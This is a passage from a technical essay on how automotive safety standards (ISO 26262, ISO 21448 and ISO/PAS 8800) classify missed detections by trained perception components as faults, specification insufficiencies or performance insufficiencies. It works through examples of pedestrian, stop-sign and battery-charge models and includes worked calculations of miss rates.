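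An analyst could use the taxonomy to explain the missed pedestrian in more than one way. The detector's weakness can be a fault introduced in development that stays "dormant" until a particular input, the "activation pattern", activates it and it produces an error. The analyst could also call the low sun itself the fault, since Avizienis and colleagues recognise external faults with natural causes, including some that enter through a system's interfaces, like noise on an input line. An external fault can usually do harm only if the system also has an internal fault, a "vulnerability". Their example is a lack of shielding against physical interference, which is comparable to a detector's inability to cope with glare.

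The table compares the vocabularies, treating the detector's weakness as the fault. The ISO 26262 column follows the usual reading, in which a detector that works as built has no fault.

| In the low-sun case | Avizienis and colleagues | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's weakness, at midday | Dormant fault | No fault | Functional insufficiency |
| Low sun behind the pedestrian | Activation pattern | No special term | Triggering condition |
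| The detector reports no pedestrian | Failure of the detector, error in the brake system | Error | Output insufficiency |
| The car does not brake | Failure | No failure, because there is no fault | Hazardous behaviour |

The columns for the taxonomy and ISO 21448 match closely, except that ISO 21448 avoids the words "fault" and "failure". In 2004, long before SOTIF had a standard, Avizienis and colleagues complained of the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for familiar threats and remedies. Some later work on SOTIF still uses the old words. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes specification insufficiencies and performance limitations as sources of "safety faults". By contrast, *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* shows the causal chains of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in a single figure but keeps functional insufficiencies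 separate from systematic failures. Its stated reason is that systematic failures are already well studied under ISO 26262, which is a reason to divide the work but leaves open whether the two differ.

### Does anything remain for performance insufficiency?

Specification insufficiencies have an obvious counterpart in both older traditions. Performance insufficiencies are harder to classify, and the definitions seem to exclude them.

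Suppose the emergency brake's detector must recognise pedestrians at 40 metres and does so in every light, but the car needs 50 metres to stop. The detector meets its requirement, but the car is still dangerous because the requirement is too weak. This is a specification insufficiency even though the requirement applies only to a component, because ISO includes derived requirements in the specification. Avizienis and colleagues similarly infer a specification fault when a service complies with its specification but is still unacceptable.

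Now suppose the requirement is 50 metres in every light, and the detector reaches only 40 in low sun. The specification was adequate but the product does not meet it, as with a program that has a bug, so this looks like an ordinary systematic fault. Werling and colleagues describe ISO 26262's approach to such cases as a "paradigm of resolving any identified error".

When a detector contributes to a hazard, it has either met its requirement or missed it. If the first case counts as an insufficient requirement and the second as a faulty detector, no case is left that is only a performance insufficiency. ISO's 2019 wording was especially vulnerable to this argument because it defined performance limitations as insufficiencies "in the implementation of the intended functionality", which also describes a bug.

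### Capability instead of conformity

The 2022 definition of a performance insufficiency refers to a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and it applies whether or not the element meets its requirement. A detector with a range of 40 metres in a car that needs 50 has a performance insufficiency whether its specification requires 40 metres, 50 metres or no particular range.

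This works only because the categories can overlap, which ISO's definitions don't rule out. The detector that meets its 40-metre requirement now has a performance insufficiency, and the requirement itself is a specification insufficiency. Engineers may have to change both, because raising the requirement to 50 metres doesn't make pedestrians safer until someone builds a detector that can meet it. ISO's first example of a SOTIF measure is a change to the vehicle's functionality or to its sensors' performance requirements, made in response to insufficiencies found in the system.

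A definition based on capability is most useful when there is no precise requirement. If the specification contains only "detect pedestrians", it is hard to say whether a detector that misses one person in low sun conforms to it, but engineers can still measure the detector's range. Learned components often lack precise requirements. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of verifying AI systems used in safety functions.

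But the reply does not separate performance insufficiencies from faults. Suppose a coding error makes the car's computer process images at half speed. ISO gives limited calculation performance as an example of a limited technical capability, yet the cause here is a software bug. The scope clause excludes this case from ISO 21448 because ISO 26262 covers it. But an analyst must already know how to tell a limit from a mistake to apply that clause.

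### Limits that belong to the technology

ISO's note on "intended behaviour" offers a way to do this by letting developers allow for the inherent limits of the technology. Every camera has trouble detecting a dark object in front of a strong light source. If the developers allowed for that, a camera that misses an object in low sun is not deviating from its intended behaviour, so it has no fault. The slow computer does deviate, because its coding error is not an inherent limit of computers.

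The 2019 version of the note described the nominal functionality, with its inherent limitations, as "fault-free". ISO removed that phrase in 2022, so the current text supports the argument less directly.

Werling and colleagues' remark that nobody intends to misdetect a pedestrian is a serious objection here. Expecting a miss is different from intending one. A developer can know that every camera will sometimes fail in low sun and still regard each failure as something the emergency brake was supposed to avoid. ISO also defines intended behaviour as the behaviour of the intended functionality, which exists at vehicle level. The note allows for the limits of components when developers describe what the whole car does. It does not define a detector that misses its own requirement as free of faults.

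It is also unclear which limits are inherent, because ISO refers to the technology "used", and the manufacturer chooses what to use. A cheap camera has inherent characteristics too, but if the manufacturer could have bought a better one, Avizienis and colleagues would class the bad decision as a deliberate, non-malicious fault. They write that such faults in development generally come from trade-offs, for example to preserve acceptable performance or to save money, and that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Two analysts could therefore agree on the facts of a case while one calls the camera's weakness a limit of the technology and the other calls it a bad purchase.

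No camera design can show a person behind a wall, so that limit is a functional insufficiency. A program that empties its list of pedestrians when a ninth appears has a systematic fault, because correct code would have avoided the error. A trained detector's misses usually fall between these two cases, since more data or a larger network might have reduced them without eliminating them.

### Requirements that allow some errors

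A more promising reply is that one miss may not show that the detector has failed its requirement. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most 1 metre. No current perception system can meet it every time, so intensive testing will always produce violations. An approach in which every identified error had to be resolved would never finish.

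Engineers can instead set a limit on how often errors occur. Suppose the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters and misses one in 2,000, so it meets its requirement. When it does miss a pedestrian, its output is still an error in the sense of ISO 26262, because *STEAM & MoSAFE* assesses perception against the true scene. The requirement need not be inadequate either, if the engineers chose the limit so that the risk from the whole car stays acceptable. If the misses contribute to hazardous behaviour, the detector can therefore have a performance insufficiency even though its specification is adequate and it meets its requirement.

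Werling and colleagues show how such limits can make sense in a system with several sensors. A camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The authors estimate the probability of a miss as *p*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1002, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 2/1002 and *p*<sub>3</sub> = 3/1002. The estimate for the first sensor is above zero because 1,000 successes do not prove that it never fails. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same person. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is

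*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>,

or about one encounter in 90,000. Testing the complete car without looking inside would take about 100,000 stops without a single failure to support the same estimate. Two of the three sensors made errors in the test, and the design expects them to. The result does depend heavily on independence, which the authors assume for a first analysis. A snowstorm that blinds all three sensors at once would make the formula useless.

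In the BMW framework, performance insufficiencies are "expected deviations from certain safety requirements" that arise from the algorithms. The engineers define variables for the size and frequency of these deviations, accept deviations that stay within what the variables describe, and simulate whether their combined effect on the car is tolerable. They do not accept bugs in this way, and deal with them under ISO 26262. *STEAM & MoSAFE* also derives requirements for AI components as upper bounds on error rates, but it counts hazardous patterns of errors over time. Avizienis and colleagues include the same idea without adding a new kind of cause. In their terms, each miss can be a service failure, but a "dependability failure" occurs only when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

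Performance insufficiencies also fit poorly into IEC 61508 because engineers estimate their error rates. According to the notes that Ladkin quotes, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events leading to them are hard to foresee. A detector's misses have a deterministic cause, like systematic failures, yet engineers estimate their rate as they do for hardware. Werling and colleagues compare their own calculation with the fault trees that ISO 26262 uses for random hardware failures. They add that performance deviations are harder to model because they often vary continuously and depend on the weather and the movements of other road users. These difficulties are a more specific reason to treat performance insufficiencies separately than ISO's general statement that the measures differ.

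Error rates do not fully resolve this difficulty, because a detector can meet an average limit while failing consistently in one condition. Suppose one encounter in 2,000 occurs in low sun. A detector could miss every pedestrian in low sun, find all the others, and still satisfy a limit of one miss in 1,000. Most engineers who knew this would reject the detector and say that the requirement should have set a separate limit for low sun, which would again make the problem a specification insufficiency. Even with that limit, the same could happen for people in dark coats in low sun, or for people in dark coats pushing bicycles.

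Engineers have to stop dividing up the conditions at some point. Werling and colleagues write that engineers can never be certain a detection requirement will hold under every new combination of environmental factors, so no list of separate limits will be complete. Whether the remaining missed detections count as a performance insufficiency or a specification gap therefore depends partly on how finely engineers divide the conditions.

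## When a trained detector misses an object, which kind of insufficiency is it?

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses a woman in a wheelchair at a crossing, at noon in good light, with every part of the car working as built. When the engineers replay the recording, the detector misses her again. In the training data they find thousands of people walking, running and pushing prams, but hardly anyone in a wheelchair. One engineer records a performance insufficiency because the detector's ability to recognise people is limited, while a colleague records a specification insufficiency because nothing the developers supplied established that a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian.

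If two engineers disagreed about whether a conventional program's failure was a specification or a performance insufficiency, they could compare the code with the requirements. When the requirement for a trained detector is as bare as "detect pedestrians", the training data are part of both the description of what it should do and the means of building it, so each engineer has a reasonable argument.

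### What counts as a pedestrian

A complete specification would give the correct output for every image the camera might record. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) considers this infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial to use until engineers define what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must find one, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate without doing something unsafe.

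Engineers can put numbers on distance, occlusion and consecutive errors. Describing what a pedestrian looks like is much harder, since the word includes a child on a sledge, a man carrying a mattress and someone in a carnival costume. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of an image, because the concept can't easily be deduced from pixel values. This is also why developers use learned components for the task. The CPS-VO talk abstract *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* gives the definition of a pedestrian as an example of a hard-to-specify concept for which learning from data is extremely useful, but warns that assessing the safety of such components becomes very challenging.

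Burton and other safety researchers call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified the "semantic gap". In the definition the 2023 paper adopts, the gap arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. The paper attributes the gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. *Safe AI* (2022) says these decisions would otherwise require properties nobody can specify, such as human intuition or ethical judgement. A human driver, for example, stops for the woman in the wheelchair without needing a definition.

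An analyst using ISO 21448 would record a dangerous semantic gap as a specification insufficiency. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the term "semantic gap" more broadly, as the discrepancy between implied and realized functionality, which would also include a detector that fails to meet a clear requirement. According to this review, developers usually close the gaps they find by adding services or operating modes. Each addition makes the vehicle more complex, and there are always more rare situations to handle.

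Sometimes engineers can avoid defining a pedestrian. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* suggests simplifying the requirement to detecting all obstacles, human or not. That would suit an emergency brake well, and it would no longer matter whether a wheelchair user resembles the pedestrians in the training data. But the engineers would still have to decide what counts as an obstacle, and a plastic bag drifting across a motorway is a difficult case.

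### How data, labels and loss stand in for a specification

Where the written requirement is incomplete, developers supply examples. Burton lists the use of training data "in place of a detailed specification" among the new safety concerns that machine learning raises. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the selected datasets an "implicit specification" and treats shortcomings in them as a form of specification insufficiency under ISO 21448.

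The mathematics of training shows how far the comparison holds. Developers typically choose the network's parameters θ to make an average over *n* examples as small as possible:

*L*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>k</sub>), *u*<sub>k</sub>).

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is an image, *u*<sub>k</sub> is its label (the positions of the people in it), and the loss function *ℓ* assigns a penalty to each difference between the network's output and the label. The choice of images determines which situations count, and the number of images of each situation determines how much it counts. The labels determine which shapes are people. Developers use the loss function to set how bad it is to miss a person compared with reporting one who is not there. A requirements document could have stated all of these choices in words.

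Because training minimises an average penalty, it can also neglect a small group. If 20 of 100,000 pedestrians in the data use wheelchairs, missing all 20 raises the average by only 0.02% of the penalty for a single miss. Training may lower the average more by improving the detection of people who walk.

Developers make similar decisions after training. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and uses a trained model to detect pedestrians. Developers choose between candidate models using a fitness function, a formula that scores each one. Borg and colleagues found that this formula encodes essential trade-offs, so the whole project team has to agree on it. One trade-off is between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Burton suggests that it may be better to tolerate some sporadic false alarms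 to minimise misses, which can be more dangerous and harder for later processing steps to catch. Balancing the two is a decision about how the car should behave, even if it appears only in a scoring formula.

But a dataset is a poor specification in one respect. A written rule such as "wheelchair users are pedestrians" applies to every wheelchair user, whereas a set of photographs covers only the people in them, and the network has to generalise to everyone else. Most people would blame the specification if the detector missed the woman at the crossing after training on three photographs of wheelchair users, but few would if it had trained on 5,000 well-labelled ones. No particular number of photographs separates a specification insufficiency from a performance insufficiency.

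Negative examples, which show things other than pedestrians, also matter. Borg and colleagues generated their training data in a simulator and concluded that this particularly limits the validity of the negative examples. Real streets contain statues, shop-window dummies and life-sized advertisements, which a simulated street has only if its designers added them.

### From a gap in the data to a missed pedestrian

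Burton proposes a causal model that puts the data and the detector's weakness at different points in one chain. The model adapts the chain of faults, errors and failures from Avizienis and colleagues' dependability taxonomy to supervised learning.

The chain starts with a cause, such as a limitation in the training data or network architecture, that produces an insufficiency in the trained model. The insufficiency remains hidden until an input, called the triggering condition, exposes it and the model produces an erroneous output. A post-processing step may still catch the error, for example by comparing the output with radar data. If it does not, and the error can lead to an unsafe action, Burton calls the result a safety-related failure.

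When the detector misses the woman in the wheelchair, the cause is the shortage of similar people in the training data, and the insufficiency is the detector's poor ability to recognise them. Her appearance in front of the camera is the triggering condition, and the missed detection is the error. The two engineers who disagree about the class may therefore have classified different things, one the cause and the other its effect in the trained model. ISO's definitions allow both classifications, provided that the data count as part of the specification.

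Burton leaves out errors caused by software or hardware faults that disturb the model's execution. If a memory fault in the car's computer changes one of the network's parameters, the detector may miss the same woman, but engineers would handle that case under ISO 26262 or IEC 61508.

Burton also analyses a pedestrian detector. To be accepted, the detector must find each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of *N* images, accurately enough to avoid collisions. Engineers have to set *N*, the range and the permitted deviations for each application. The detector may miss pedestrians because it lacks generalisation, meaning that the model performs poorly on inputs unlike its training examples. Burton lists "under-specification" as one cause of this insufficiency and a balanced training set as a remedy. Here a weakness in specification causes a weakness in performance, and engineers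 correct it by changing the data.

Safety engineers can also express the two classes in a formula that Burton calls a safety contract:

for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)).

If an input satisfies the assumptions *A* about the surroundings and the rest of the car, the output of the model *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*. For example, *A* might be that the camera works and it is daylight, and *G* might be that the detector locates every pedestrian within 50 metres. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* associates specification insufficiencies with uncertainty about the possible inputs, the assumptions and the guarantees. It associates performance insufficiencies with unpredictable performance of *M*, such as how it reacts to unfamiliar events or small changes in the image.

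This division is clear only in theory, because nobody can write *A* and *G* completely, for the same reasons that nobody can completely specify a pedestrian. Nobody can prove the contract for every input either, so Burton instead requires that the guarantees hold for a minimum share of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in the ODD. Burton adds that engineers can never know the true distribution of inputs perfectly for something as complex as automated driving.

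### Where in development the cause lies

Analysts can look for the cause of a missed pedestrian at each stage of development. The table gives an example from each stage and its usual class. The table largely follows the structure of the safety argument in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*.

| Stage | Possible cause of the miss | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the inputs | The description of the ODD omits wheelchair users | Specification insufficiency |
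| Deriving requirements | The permitted error rate is too high for the car to be safe | Specification insufficiency |
| Selecting data | Very few training images contain wheelchair users | Specification insufficiency, if the data count as a specification |
| Labelling | Staff leave wheelchair users unmarked | Specification insufficiency, on the same condition |
| Choosing a model | The network is too simple for the variety of people on the road | Performance insufficiency |
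| Training | The network fits irrelevant details of the training images | Performance insufficiency |
| Deployment | Engineers shrink the network to fit the car's computer, and it loses accuracy | Performance insufficiency |
| Execution | A bug or a memory fault corrupts the calculation | Fault under ISO 26262 |
| Operation | A new kind of mobility scooter becomes common | Either, depending on whether the specification should have covered it |

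Labelling errors can cause misses that testing doesn't reveal, because developers use labels for both training and testing. Suppose labellers mark wheelchairs as vehicles and leave their users unmarked. Training then penalises the detector for reporting these people. The test images have the same omission, so a missed wheelchair user counts as a correct result. The 2023 paper warns that manual labelling can have a high error rate and that unconscious bias may concentrate the errors in particular classes.

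The classification also depends on why a label is wrong. If the written labelling rules exclude wheelchair users, the rules are inadequate and the kind of insufficiency is clear enough. If the rules include them but a tired employee skips some, the mistake is much like a programmer introducing a bug, which again raises the question of whether insufficiencies are really systematic faults.

A dataset that is too small is harder to classify than one with unsuitable contents. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* attributes good performance to a match between the difficulty of the task, the expressiveness of the network and the complexity it reaches in training. A very large network on a simple task may overfit, or fit noise. A small network, or one trained on too little data, may miss relationships that matter for a difficult task such as object detection. The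 paper therefore lists too little data as a source of performance insufficiencies, although it classes unsuitable data as a specification problem. The two are hard to separate because a small dataset usually lacks rare cases, which makes it unrepresentative as well.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, attribute the limitations of neural networks to "nature" (intrinsic properties of the architecture) or "nurture" (external factors such as biased data, insufficient training or poor labelling). Better data or training can often correct nurture problems, while nature problems are harder to resolve. This distinction helps in planning a repair, but it does not match ISO's. It groups insufficient training with bad labels under nurture, whereas an analyst using the table would class insufficient training as a performance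 insufficiency.

Deployment can introduce a weakness that no test during development would reveal. The car's computer may calculate with less precision than the machines used for training, or engineers may prune parts of the network to save memory and time. Pavlitska and colleagues note that such optimisations typically reduce accuracy or robustness. The resulting limitation fits ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency well. A bug in the conversion software could have the same effect, but the cause would then be a systematic fault in a tool.

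Engineers can test some of these explanations. For example, they could add 5,000 images of wheelchair users, retrain the same network and see whether the misses disappear. If so, the shortage of data was a cause. But a larger network might have learned enough from the original images, in which case the choice of network was also a cause. Engineers can use such experiments to find out which changes work, but they still have to decide which ones they should have made originally.

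### AI elements in ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published the guidance document *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), ahead of a planned ISO 8800 series. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, and focuses mainly on machine learning. It keeps the existing division between malfunctions and insufficiencies. Developers tailor or extend the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system, and use an extension of the concepts and guidance in ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

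The ISO draft of August 2024 named Part 4 (system-level development), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes) of ISO 26262 as the parts concerned. The published introduction refers to the series in general, but an annex still analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

According to its scope clause, ISO intends the document to address undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". An AI element can be a trained model or a larger system that contains one. In slides about the planned scope, Simkin (2021) listed the causes as functional insufficiencies, "classic systematic faults" and random hardware faults. The word "classic" leaves room for the view that an insufficiency in a trained model is a newer kind of systematic fault.

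ISO/PAS 8800's main addition on functional insufficiencies is a causal model of where they come from, which developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Clause 6.7 covers the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and the classification of errors by their impact on safety. According to UL, a testing and certification company, the chain is meant to identify the root causes of functional insufficiencies. In 2022, while the document was being prepared, Burton recommended that it refer to a causal model of safety.

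For the detector that missed the woman in the wheelchair, an analyst would first check whether the computer ran the trained model correctly. If it did, the analyst would treat the miss as an insufficiency and work back along the chain to find the root cause. The same extension of ISO 21448 covers specification and performance insufficiencies, so the analyst can start before deciding which kind it is. The root cause then helps the analyst decide what to change.

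The cause of a missed object may lie outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level activities under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. In their view, this assumption does not hold for level 3 systems. If one of those targets is wrong, there will be nothing to correct in the causal chain inside the AI element.

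### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a trained traffic-sign detector. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for the British Standards Institution (BSI). Hawkins covers only errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that engineers deal separately with hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer that runs the model.

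Engineers start with a vehicle-level requirement, the permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the number of signs a car is likely to pass to find the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera records many images of each sign as the car approaches, so they also work out how many successful detections the car needs, and how early it needs them, given its speed and braking distance. In the example, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, and must locate the sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

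Even short requirements can be ambiguous. For places without a stop sign, Hawkins requires that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means the detector must be right in more than 99% of such frames. But a developer could read it as forbidding only false reports made with more than 99% confidence, and would then build a much less cautious system.

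Developers next translate these requirements into machine-learning requirements. The example uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90 over specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins notes that developers must justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. If a detector scored 0.90 but missed stop signs in 10% of nearby images, it would meet the machine-learning requirement but violate the vehicle's requirement, so the insufficiency would lie in the translation.

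The data requirements follow from the machine-learning requirements, and Hawkins calls them an "encoding" of those requirements. They cover the origin of the images, the accuracy of the labels, the balance between types of sign and the range of conditions. For example, staff must draw each box around the entire sign even if a branch hides part of it. In practice, these data requirements are the implicit specification, although the developers have made much of it explicit.

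The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, all from German roads, but the car is to drive in the United Kingdom. Developers remove the images of signs that British roads do not have, which keeps the detector from learning irrelevant signs but does not supply the British signs that Germany lacks. If the detector missed one of those signs, the cause would be the selection of data, even though the written requirements refer to the British regulations. The developers also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the classes. The detector will then be unable to tell a deer warning from a warning about another animal, so this decision about data also changes what the component does.

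Another requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of light, obstruction and damage give 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that would be 74,304 cases, more than the number of images, although some combinations cannot occur. Hawkins reports that too few samples have heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* says that synthetic data reduce the risk of labelling errors but may not match real conditions closely enough, which could leave triggering conditions undiscovered.

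The final tests show the detector's performance limits. The developers consider fog especially hard for the car's sensors and want the detector to spot stop signs in it at least as well as a competent human driver. They add artificial haze to the images and increase it until the score falls too low. The selected model reaches a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If real fog exceeds that level but is within the range the requirements cover, a missed sign is clearly a performance insufficiency. If the developers had never mentioned fog, the same miss would also suggest a specification insufficiency.

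Hawkins also describes how developers report known insufficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add other safeguards. Developers don't have to decide which kind of insufficiency they have found before reporting it.

### AI that does not watch the road

ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on proper situational awareness, which the system derives from sensors and algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. Development of this unit falls outside the scope of ISO 21448 but within that of ISO/PAS 8800.

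*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar case, a trained model that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. If the model underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery. Overcharging can generate excessive heat and, in extreme cases, cause thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. The system has no camera, lidar or radar, so the researchers use ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

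They apply ISO 26262 to the whole function, its conventional elements and the parts of the AI system that are not trained models, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model. A simple conventional monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the model's output to prevent the most dangerous outcome. In their account of safety analysis, the root cause of an AI error may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the model's design.

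Battery behaviour changes with age and temperature. Suppose the developers trained the estimator only on new batteries, and it underestimates the charge of a ten-year-old one. As with the missed wheelchair user, the training data left out relevant cases and the model performs poorly on them. ISO 21448 does not extend to this system, so an analyst using only that standard and ISO 26262 would have to call the problem a systematic fault or leave it unclassified. ISO/PAS 8800 lets the analyst treat it as a functional insufficiency.

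### Splitting up a miss rate

A calculation can show how much of the answer depends on what engineers count as the specification. The one below is an illustration with invented figures, and neither ISO nor Burton uses it. It needs four miss rates, each the share of pedestrians that a detector misses or may miss:

- the operational rate, on the people it meets in real traffic
- the specified-input rate, on the mixture of people that the engineers have specified
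- the required rate, which is the highest rate the requirements allow
- the tolerable rate, which is the highest rate at which the car is acceptably safe

The amount by which the detector exceeds the tolerable rate is

operational − tolerable = (operational − specified-input) + (specified-input − required) + (required − tolerable).

The equation holds for any figures because the intermediate rates cancel. The difference between the operational and specified-input rates is an input gap, which arises when the engineers specify the wrong mixture of people. The difference between the specified-input and required rates is a performance gap, since it compares the detector with its requirement under the specified conditions. The difference between the required and tolerable rates is a target gap, which arises when the requirement is too lax. Input and target gaps are both gaps in the specification.

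Let the required and tolerable rates both be 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000 pedestrians. In real traffic, 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 5% of them. It misses 0.01% of everyone else. The operational rate is

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.001098,

about eleven times the tolerable rate. The excess is 0.000998. Among a million pedestrians the detector misses 1,098, of whom 1,000 use wheelchairs.

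The following table divides this excess under different specifications. The detector and the traffic are the same in every row.

| Specification | Input gap | Performance gap | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheelchair users | 0.000998 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% wheelchair users | 0.0007485 | 0.0002495 | 0 |
| 2% wheelchair users | 0 | 0.000998 | 0 |
| 2% wheelchair users, but a required rate of 0.0012 | 0 | −0.000102 | 0.0011 |

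If the specified mixture contains no wheelchair users, the detector meets its requirement exactly and the whole excess is a specification gap. If the specification includes them at their true frequency, the whole excess becomes a performance gap. At 0.5%, the engineers have included wheelchair users but underestimated how common they are, and three quarters of the excess is still due to the specification. In the last row, the requirement is so lax that the performance gap is negative, but the target gap is large enough to outweigh it. An error in breaking down the vehicle's acceptable risk would appear in the target gap. Werling and colleagues find this breakdown step missing for level 3 systems. *STEAM & MoSAFE* sketches it by starting from an upper bound on collision probability and deriving bounds on how often the hazardous behaviour may occur in different scenarios.

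The calculation also shows a weakness in the safety contract. If the assumptions exclude wheelchair users, the contract requires nothing of the detector when it encounters one. Burton's probability then leaves these people out of both the successes and the total, so the detector appears acceptably safe however many of them it misses. Burton recognises that engineers must argue separately that the assumptions are valid and remain so during operation.

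Tests can have the same gap. If engineers tested the detector on 10,000 pedestrians, none of them wheelchair users, they would expect one miss and accept the detector. If they tested it on 10,000 people drawn from real traffic, they would expect about eleven misses, ten of them among the 200 wheelchair users. To choose the second test, they would have to know the mix of people in real traffic, or at least suspect that the detector had trouble with wheelchair users.

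The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on the specified mixture, but for a trained detector they often don't. Suppose the written description of the ODD says that 2% of people are wheelchair users, but the training data contain none. An engineer who takes the written description as the specification finds a performance gap of 0.000998. One who also regards the dataset as a specification can call the same 0.000998 an input gap, because the dataset omits people the car will meet. Both would probably add wheelchair users to the training data.

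## Why do analysts classify the same failure differently?

Published SOTIF analyses differ much as the two engineers did about the woman in the wheelchair, and not only about training data. Authors tend to give one example of each kind of insufficiency without defending the choice, so readers see the conflicts only when they compare examples from different works.

### A detection range that is too short

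ISO 21448 classifies a short detection range as a performance insufficiency, while *STEAM & MoSAFE* classifies a badly chosen range as a specification insufficiency. The paper's example of a performance insufficiency is an object detector that finds too few obstacles. The paper therefore separates the required detection range, which someone chose, from how reliably the detector finds obstacles. ISO's example describes only the device, regardless of who chose the range.

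A similar limit appears in the study by Conrad and Schildbach of a trajectory planner, the program that works out a car's path for the next few seconds. Their planner looks 6 seconds ahead. If a stationary queue lies just beyond that horizon and the car is going too fast to stop within it, the car may hit the queue. The authors respond by limiting the car's speed to

*v*<sub>max</sub> = *N* × *t* × *a*,

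where *N* is the number of planning steps (120), *t* is the length of a step (0.05 seconds) and *a* is the deceleration the car can achieve in the worst road conditions. At 10 m/s², the hardest braking in the study, the limit would be 216 km/h, well above the system's top speed of 130 km/h. The original ODD also included roads with a friction coefficient of 0.15, which is about as slippery as ice. There the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², and the limit falls to about 32 km/h.

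The same horizon is therefore long enough on a dry motorway but far too short on an icy one. The planner's specification sets the horizon at 6 seconds, which suggests a specification insufficiency. But the horizon also limits what the planner can do, and the modules that feed it predict other vehicles' movements only 6 seconds ahead. Conrad and Schildbach list the short horizon as one of 14 functional insufficiencies. They define specification and performance insufficiencies but do not assign any of the 14 to either category.

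### An animal missing from the training data

UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article about ISO/PAS 8800, describes a model whose training dataset contains no examples of a certain kind of animal. The model later fails to detect such an animal on the road or misidentifies it. UL attributes the incomplete dataset to insufficient specification. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, and it may reveal a specification insufficiency.

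In their *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny and colleagues instead discuss such gaps, situations without any training data, under "performance limitations inherent to ML", which the SOTIF approach allows but manages. One reason for the difference is that they were writing about the preliminary specification of 2019, which had no term for a specification insufficiency. Another is that UL treats the gap as something the developers left out, while Delseny and colleagues hold that every learned component will meet situations its training data did not cover, however careful the developers are.

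*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the supplier Bosch, gives a similar example. A hypothetical road sign requires drivers to stop and is within the scope of the system, but the network has never been trained on anything like it. The paper calls this lack of training a "safety concern", its term for the source of a functional insufficiency in a network, and does not say which kind of insufficiency results. ISO's road-sign example is a specification insufficiency because the specification omits the sign. The Bosch sign is in scope, so the specification may well cover it, in which case the shortfall would be in the network.

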